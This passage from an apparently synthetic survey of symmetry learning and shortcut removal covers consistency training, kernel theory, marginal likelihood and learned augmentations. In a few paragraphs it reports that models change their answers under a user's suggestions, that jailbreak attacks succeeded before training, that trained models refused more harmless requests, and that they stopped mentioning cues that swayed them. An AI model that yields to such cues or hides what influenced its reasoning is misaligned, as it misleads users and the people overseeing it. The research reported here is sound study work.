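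| Pictures | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, hair color | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, first version | 55.1% | not available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, second version | 34.1% | not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

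The results with exact edits are excellent, but the library already contained the operations these benchmarks needed, so the method only had to choose the right ones. Generated edits are a more realistic test. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

### Training language models to ignore a remark

Language models often change their answer when a user adds a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the suggestion. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) first collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to ordinary questions. It then added suggestions of randomly chosen answers to the questions and trained the model to give its original responses anyway. A control model was trained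 on its own responses to questions with no suggestions added.

They trained against only this one cue and tested eight others. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer:

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
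|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Demonstration with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares that mark the right answers in the demonstrations | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight unseen cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

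The effect of the trained cue fell by 86 percent, and the average effect of the unseen cues fell by 37 percent. Further training alone accounted for part of this, so the improvement over the control was only a little more than a quarter. Varied wording also mattered, as the average reduction was 20 percent with a single version of the suggestion.

Training had almost no effect on the order cue. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no remark to ignore. Swapping the two responses in training would target this cue directly.

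*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for suggested answers with newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the requests came with misleading instructions. In one test, such attacks succeeded 67.8 percent of the time before training and 2.9 percent afterward, though the model also refused more harmless requests. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar types of attack, so it doesn't show how well the training transfers to new ones. The researchers note that people still have to choose the cues, and that consistency helps only if the model behaves well without them.

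More recent tests of transfer are less encouraging. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to ignore arguments for wrong answers. Standard consistency training reduced the average effect of five cues that were not used in training in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT OSS 20B, where the effect of one cue increased. Both models also became less likely to mention a cue when it changed their answer, which makes the influence harder to notice.

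Their alternative trains only on how often the model chooses the suggested answer. If it does so 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it, the reward for a response is

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. Following the cue earns −0.21, and not following it earns 0.14. The rest of the response is free to vary. This version reduced the average effect of unseen cues in both models and largely preserved their tendency to mention the cue.

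*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two models. All four reduced the effect of the trained cue, but they had a weaker effect on five other types of cue. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version that Chua and colleagues used barely affected the unseen cues. The two groups' experiments differ in several ways. For example, Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question, while Chua and colleagues varied its position.

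The cue's position mattered a great deal. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect on either model. Suggestions of correct answers lost about as much influence as suggestions of wrong ones, so the models had learned to give the trained cue less weight without judging whether it was right.

Some transfer is plausible, because different cues may affect a model through the same mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) attributes the influence of several types of cue to one circuit that forms during pretraining. Consistency training weakened the cue's effect, but Gupta and colleagues found that this circuit was still active afterward. Resetting its attention heads to their state without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent.

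### Finding the cue that survived

If a model still fails after relabeled training, the following procedure can help identify the remaining cue:

1. List the cues that the training transformations leave unchanged, such as position, length, word overlap and style. This takes knowledge of the task, because training data alone can't reveal which cues are misleading.
2. Try to predict the answer from each cue alone. If this works better than guessing, the cue offers a possible shortcut.
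3. Change one cue at a time while keeping the right answer and the other cues the same. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this on UrbanCars by removing either the background or the object.
4. Reverse the correlation between the cue and the answer, so that a model using the shortcut does worse than guessing.
5. Measure the model's margin as well as its answers, and compare the change with that from irrelevant edits.
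6. Test combinations of cues, including cues that point to the right answer.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a reversal test that swapped the roles certain tokens had always had in the training data. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, although they generalized well when trained without this correlation between token and role. Models with larger vocabularies passed even after training with the full correlation. Variety can therefore sometimes prevent a shortcut that relabeling has not fully removed.

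Measuring margins is important because shortcuts can hide each other. Suppose the real rule contributes 2 to the margin, and position and length contribute 3 each:

| Change | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | right |
| Position reversed | 2 | right |
| Length reversed | 2 | right |
| Both reversed | −4 | wrong |

Changing one cue at a time never changes the answer, but it lowers the margin from 8 to 2, which reveals both shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, a test that counted only changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while measuring the margin revealed all eight.

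The remedy depends on the cue. Random reordering can remove a position cue if order doesn't matter to the task, and balancing the answers at each length can remove a length cue. If a model resists a remark only at the start of a prompt, the training data should include such remarks in other places too. The tests for all the cues are worth repeating after each correction, including those for cues that seemed harmless before.

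## When the right symmetry is unknown

All the methods so far need someone to choose the transformations. If nobody knows which ones leave the answer unchanged, a network might learn them from its training data, or a separate method might search for them. Both can succeed under the right conditions, but some questions about symmetry cannot be answered from the training data, however many examples it contains.

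### Symmetries that only some classes show

A child turns toys over in every direction but usually finds heavy furniture upright. Perin and Deny ask whether a network with such uneven experience would recognize an overturned chair. Their digit experiment, described earlier, suggests it would not. The fully connected network, the convolutional network and the image transformer did about as well on new pictures in familiar orientations as on their training pictures, but much worse when one digit appeared in the orientation it had lacked in training. They didn't improve even after more than 1,000 passes over the data, although some networks suddenly begin to generalize after very long training.

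For networks that average over a distribution of weights, *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which training preserves equivariance even if nobody knows the symmetry. One condition is that the likelihood, the part of the objective that depends on the data, is invariant. Leaving one orientation of one class out of the data violates this condition, so the result no longer applies.

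Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In this limit, training amounts to kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture fixes the similarity measure, called the kernel, before training begins.

Suppose there are two digits, labeled +1 and −1, in N orientations each, and one of the 2N pictures is missing from training. Arrange the pictures in a circle that alternates between the two digits. If similarity depends only on the distance along the circle, the error for the missing picture is

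error = (1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ)

The values λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Each corresponds to one wave pattern around the circle and measures how strongly the kernel weights that pattern. The labels follow the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, whose eigenvalue is λ_alt.

Two digits with two orientations each give four pictures. Let a be the similarity between the two orientations of one digit, let b be the similarity between pictures of different digits, and let each picture's similarity to itself be 1. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and λ_alt = 1 + a − 2b. If the right label is +1, the network predicts 1 − error, so its prediction has the right sign when the error is below 1.

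| Case | a | b | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits look alike, orientations differ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82, wrong |
| Digits are easier to tell apart | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05, barely right |
| Orientations look more alike | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25, right |
| Network treats both orientations as identical | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1, right |

The second row shows the effect of class separation, and the third shows the effect of orbit density, which increases with the number of orientations. In all four rows, the training data include both orientations of the other digit, which is evidence that a half turn preserves the label. But the kernel doesn't change in response, so this evidence has no effect on how the network treats the incomplete digit. The transformers that succeeded on template tasks don't contradict this, because their architecture makes similarity depend mainly on the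 template when strings share no symbols.

The theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, but in real networks it changes, and Perin and Deny cite evidence that it quickly becomes better suited to the task. The formula also requires the digits to form a circle, which real digits don't, so the researchers averaged the similarities to obtain one. With 13 pictures per class, the formula still predicted which pairs of digits were harder, but not the size of the error. The theory also can't fully explain why a convolutional network that averages its features over the whole picture made few errors on rotated digits. But Perin and Deny observed the failure itself in ordinary finite networks, so it doesn't depend on the theory.

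### Why training error does not reveal a symmetry

We can't choose between a network with a symmetry and one without it by comparing their training errors, because the unrestricted network can represent every function that the restricted one can. Its lowest possible training error is therefore never higher. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a function of two numbers that stays the same when they are swapped. The model without this symmetry fit the training data slightly better but generalized worse.

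They recommend comparing the models' marginal likelihoods instead. This is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions a model can represent, weighted by how probable each function was before training. In the same/different task with the letters A, B and C, the training data label AA and BB "same" and AB and BA "different". If all functions in a model are equally probable at the start, the marginal likelihood is the share that agrees with these labels:

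| Assumed symmetry | Possible functions | Functions that fit | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 32 | 1/16 |
| A and B are interchangeable | 32 | 8 | 1/4 |
| All three letters are interchangeable | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Every model contains a function with no training error, but the symmetric ones have a higher marginal likelihood because they predict some training labels from others. Without a symmetry, each of the four labels has probability 1/2. With a symmetry, the label of AA determines that of BB, and the label of AB determines that of BA, so only two labels are uncertain. If the task were to detect an A, the symmetry would be wrong, since AA and BB would have different labels, and both symmetric models would have a marginal likelihood of zero.

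The last two rows are tied because C never occurs in training. The marginal likelihood shows that A and B are interchangeable, but it provides no evidence about C, and a model needs that evidence to handle CC and CD.

### Learning how far a symmetry extends

Marginal likelihoods are hard to compute for neural networks. Augerino, a method from Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, avoids the calculation by adding a small reward for invariance to the ordinary training objective. For rotations, it works as follows:

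1. Choose a starting value for θ, the largest rotation allowed.
2. Turn each training picture by a random angle between −θ and θ.
3. Adjust both the network's weights and θ to reduce the training error minus λθ², where λ is a small positive number.
4. At test time, average the predictions for several randomly turned copies.

While the rotations are harmless, the training error barely depends on θ, so even a small reward makes θ grow. Once the rotations turn some examples into ones with different labels, the training error rises sharply and θ stops growing.

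Benton and colleagues tested this on tasks that call for different amounts of invariance. On digits rotated by any angle, Augerino learned the full range of rotations and reached 98.9 percent accuracy. In another task, the label depended on which of two video game characters was in the picture and whether that character was upright or upside down. The pictures were tilted by up to 45 degrees from either position, and Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees whether θ started too large or too small. When the label was the angle of a face, the range shrank almost to nothing. These results are encouraging because partial invariance is difficult to specify by hand.

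The reward itself is somewhat arbitrary, however. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, point out that its effect depends on how one expresses the transformations as numbers. They instead approximate the marginal likelihood of a deep network by

log marginal likelihood ≈ log fit − ½ log det(H/2π)

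The first term includes the prior probability of the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the fit worsens when the weights move away from their trained values, so the second term penalizes solutions that require very precise weights. The method adjusts the ranges of six kinds of transformation to increase this quantity during training and needs no separate validation data. It achieved the following accuracy, with CIFAR-10 being a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

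| Pictures | No learned invariance | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, turned by any angle | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Clothing, turned by any angle | 77.6% | 77.8% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten digits, turned by any angle | 93.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

The last two rows come from fully connected networks. Augerino gained almost nothing on the rotated clothing images, so its small reward is not always enough. The marginal-likelihood method is more reliable but slower, since averaging over S transformed copies multiplies the computation by about S. It can also learn the wrong invariance. On scaled CIFAR-10 images, it sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of changes in size, although accuracy still improved.

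### Learning the transformations themselves

Both methods choose from a list of known transformations. Without such a list, one can try to learn an infinitesimal generator, a rule that assigns a direction and speed to every point. Following the rule for longer produces a larger transformation of the same kind. For example, giving each point (x₁, x₂) the velocity (−x₂, x₁) rotates the plane, and giving every point the same velocity shifts it.

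Ko, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data*, represent the generators with a small neural network. Training adjusts the generators to improve a validity score, which measures whether a transformed example is still acceptable. A generator that changed nothing would always produce acceptable examples, so they fix each generator's overall strength. They also penalize generators for resembling one another and for changing abruptly between neighboring points.

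For photographs, the score compares the features that a trained classifier extracts before and after the transformation. Ko and colleagues looked for ten generators in CIFAR-10. The first six corresponded to combinations of shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating, and the other four mainly distorted the edges of the picture. Augmentation with the learned transformations raised accuracy from 92.4 to 94.9 percent, about the same as standard hand-chosen augmentation (95.1 percent). However, the score depends on what the existing classifier ignores, so if that classifier relied on a shortcut, the method could treat the real cue as irrelevant.

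The results on differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the height of a wave change over time, are more impressive. There the score measures how badly a transformed solution violates the equation, so the equation must be known in advance. The method found the known symmetries of five equations, as well as some approximate ones that standard mathematical techniques don't find. With 32 training examples of one wave equation, augmentation with the exact symmetries reduced the error by 25 percent, and adding an approximate one increased the reduction to 53 percent.

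LieAugmenter, from Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, needs neither the equation nor a pretrained classifier. It learns the generators as matrices L₁, L₂ and so on, together with the prediction network. For each example, it draws random numbers w₁, w₂ and so on and applies the transformation

g = exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

where exp is the matrix exponential. It transforms the right answer in the matching way and penalizes the network for predicting anything else. If g isn't a symmetry, these transformed examples conflict with the original data and the error rises. Additional terms discourage transformations that barely change the input and generators that duplicate one another.

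Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, with unlimited noise-free data, the best solution contains only real symmetries. This requires that the prediction error alone determines a unique best function and that small learned transformations keep inputs within the range of possible inputs. Even then, the full symmetry and a small part of it score equally well on the main objective, since both produce no error. The proof guarantees the full symmetry only if the learned group has the same number of dimensions as the real one.

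In a test on rotated digits, either the training and test pictures covered all angles, or the training pictures covered one half of the circle and the test pictures the other half:

| Method | All angles in training | Test angles missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.2% | 55.2% |
| Augerino with a larger search space | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| LieGAN, which learns transformations that preserve the input distribution | 98.7% | 91.6% |
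| LieAugmenter | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Augmentation with the known rotations | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The paper describes LieAugmenter as matching the known rotations on the missing angles, but its average accuracy was 8 points lower and varied considerably between runs. It still did far better than ordinary training. On data with no continuous symmetry, LieAugmenter still produced a simple generator, but a different one in each run, so disagreement between runs can serve as a warning that the data may have no such symmetry.

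### Why relabelings are harder to discover

None of these methods can learn to swap two symbols. The determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries, so it is always positive, but a matrix that swaps two symbols has determinant −1. A cycle of three symbols has determinant 1 and is reachable, but the path to it passes through matrices that mix the symbols. A digit that is partly a 3 and partly a 7 has no meaning in Sudoku, so the method cannot measure the effect of a gradual change. Reflections cause the same difficulty, and Ko and colleagues added left-right flips by hand. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) looks for signs of symmetry in a function's frequency spectrum instead of searching through transformations, but it also covers only continuous symmetries.

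*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) starts from a known finite group, such as all relabelings of nine digits, and uses a statistical test on labeled data to find the unknown subgroup that leaves the answer unchanged. The paper proves that this is possible in polynomial time with statistically optimal error rates. The proof assumes that the answer is a sufficiently smooth function of the input and that the subgroup makes up at least some fixed share of the known group. In killer sudoku, the subgroup would contain only 2 of the 362,880 relabelings.

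One can search for symmetries by hand, using a trusted solver to test each of the 36 swaps of two digits. The swaps that pass divide the digits into sets whose members are interchangeable, because if 3 can trade places with 5, and 5 with 7, then 3 can trade places with 7. But this search misses symmetries made of swaps that are invalid on their own. For example, replacing each digit d with 10 − d in killer sudoku combines four such swaps.

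### When the data cannot decide

A better search cannot solve every case. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pairs of inputs and labels are not enough to determine which features have a stable relation to the label. Their example uses handwritten digits whose shape and color each take one of two values, as does the label. The examples fall into four groups:

| Features that agree with the label | Share of examples |
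|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% |
| Only shape | 11.25% |
| Only color | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In the first, the label depends on shape and agrees with it 75 percent of the time. The color then depends on the label. In the second, the label depends on color and agrees with it 85 percent of the time, while the shape depends on the label. The data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two laboratories, and the strength of the misleading relation differs between them:

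| | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First process, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| First process, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Second process, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Second process, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments mixed | 75% | 85% |

Suppose the misleading feature agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time in a new environment. A model that follows shape is then 75 percent accurate under the first process and 10 percent accurate under the second. A model that follows color is 10 percent accurate under the first and 85 percent accurate under the second. No method that receives only the mixed data can choose correctly in both cases, because the two processes produce identical data.

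This also limits methods that search for symmetries. Under the first process, the model should ignore color, so swapping the two colors is the right symmetry. But in the mixed data, the label agrees with the shape 94 percent of the time when the color matches the shape and 35 percent of the time when it doesn't. Swapping the colors therefore changes the best prediction, so a method that looks for invariances in the data would reject the swap.

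Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments. They compared ordinary training with EIIL, which guesses the environments from a preliminary model, and with invariant risk minimization, which receives the real environments and looks for features that work the same way in all of them. The misleading feature was reversed in the test data:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when color is stable |
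|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL looks like a solution if one tests it only on the first version. It succeeds there because its built-in assumptions happen to fit.

Several kinds of information can break the tie:

- **Known environments.** In the example, the stable feature is the one whose agreement with the label is the same in both environments. This fails if a misleading feature also happens to stay constant.
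- **A related variable.** The time or place of each observation can stand in for the environment. Lin and colleagues show that it must add nothing about the label once the stable features are known, and that for every misleading feature, some way of splitting the data by this variable must change the feature's relation to the label.
- **Interventions.** Someone can recolor a digit and check whether the right label changes. Alavi relies on edits of this kind, which require a reliable way to tell whether the edit preserved the label.
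- **Expert knowledge.** Someone who knows that people assigned the labels by looking at shapes doesn't need a test.

The choice of the related variable matters. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in photographs of faces, where gender was a misleading cue, using annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses" as related variables. The lowest accuracy in any test environment was 47.6 percent with one annotation, the same as with ordinary training, but rose to 67.3 percent with seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0 percent with gender itself as the environment. In classifying land from satellite data, location worked better than climate, probably because climate directly helps to predict what grows in a place and so violates the first requirement.

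### Assuming a symmetry until the data contradict it

When the training data don't show whether a symmetry holds, a method needs a default assumption. In *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2022) start with a known list of possible symmetries and assume that all of them hold. They then search for the ones that the classifier must break to predict the labels, and keep the rest. Under certain conditions, the resulting classifier performs equally well on the training distribution and on data with new transformations.

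When the letter task is to detect an A, the labels of AA and BB rule out swapping A and B, but nothing rules out swapping B and C, so this default keeps that symmetry. In the same/different task, the training data contain no C, so they can't rule out swapping C with A or B. The default therefore extends the rule to CC and CD, whereas the marginal likelihood was tied. This is the right choice here, but it would be wrong if C had a special role that the training data didn't reveal.

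Mouli and Ribeiro tested the approach on two physics tasks. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a pendulum example in which the method identified the initial potential energy as something the prediction should ignore. The survey also notes that someone has to specify the candidate transformations. The default can't help with the colored digits, because color improves predictions on the training data even when it is misleading.

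### Working with an uncertain symmetry

One can also make a network favor a symmetry without enforcing it exactly, an approach known as soft equivariance. Van der Wilk and colleagues define a version called insensitivity, which requires only that a random transformation t rarely changes the output much:

P([f(x) − f(tx)]² > L) < ε

A classifier can then ignore small rotations of a 6 and still distinguish it from a 9. Augerino's limited range and LieAugmenter's adjustable penalty both allow this compromise.

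A simple calculation shows when a compromise helps. Split a network's output into its orbit average and the remainder, and multiply the remainder by a number s between 0 and 1. Setting s = 0 enforces the symmetry, and s = 1 ignores it. Let d² be the mean square of the real departure from symmetry and v the variance of the network's unbiased estimate of it. The part of the error that depends on s is

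(1 − s)²d² + s²v

which is smallest at s = d²/(d² + v). If d² = 0.01 and v = 0.04, the best value is s = 0.2, with an error of 0.008. Enforcing the symmetry gives 0.010 and ignoring it gives 0.040. With more data v shrinks, so the best s moves toward 1 unless the symmetry is exact. In practice d² is unknown, and one has to choose the strength by testing.

The test data should differ from the training data in the way the candidate symmetry is supposed to handle. In the rotated-digit experiment, using known rotations improved accuracy by only 3 points when training covered all angles, but by 44 points on angles missing from training. An ordinary test set could easily make a valuable symmetry look unimportant, or make a harmful one look safe if the examples it would damage are rare.

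Ilse and colleagues' selection method is a partial substitute when data from several sources are available but no new source is. From a list of ten picture transformations, it keeps the one that best hides which source a picture came from, along with any others that hide it about as well, judged by a statistical test. The method can find the right transformation only if it is on the list.

Trying small groups before large ones is also safer. Every subgroup of a valid group is valid, so starting too small only loses some of the benefit, while a group that is too large can force errors. In a task with letters and digits, for example, one might first shuffle a few letters that seem interchangeable, then all the letters, and then the letters and digits together. If accuracy on the shifted data falls at any step, the previous group is the better choice. If accuracy stays the same, the larger group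 may still be useful for symbols that the test data don't contain, but that is again an assumption about the task.
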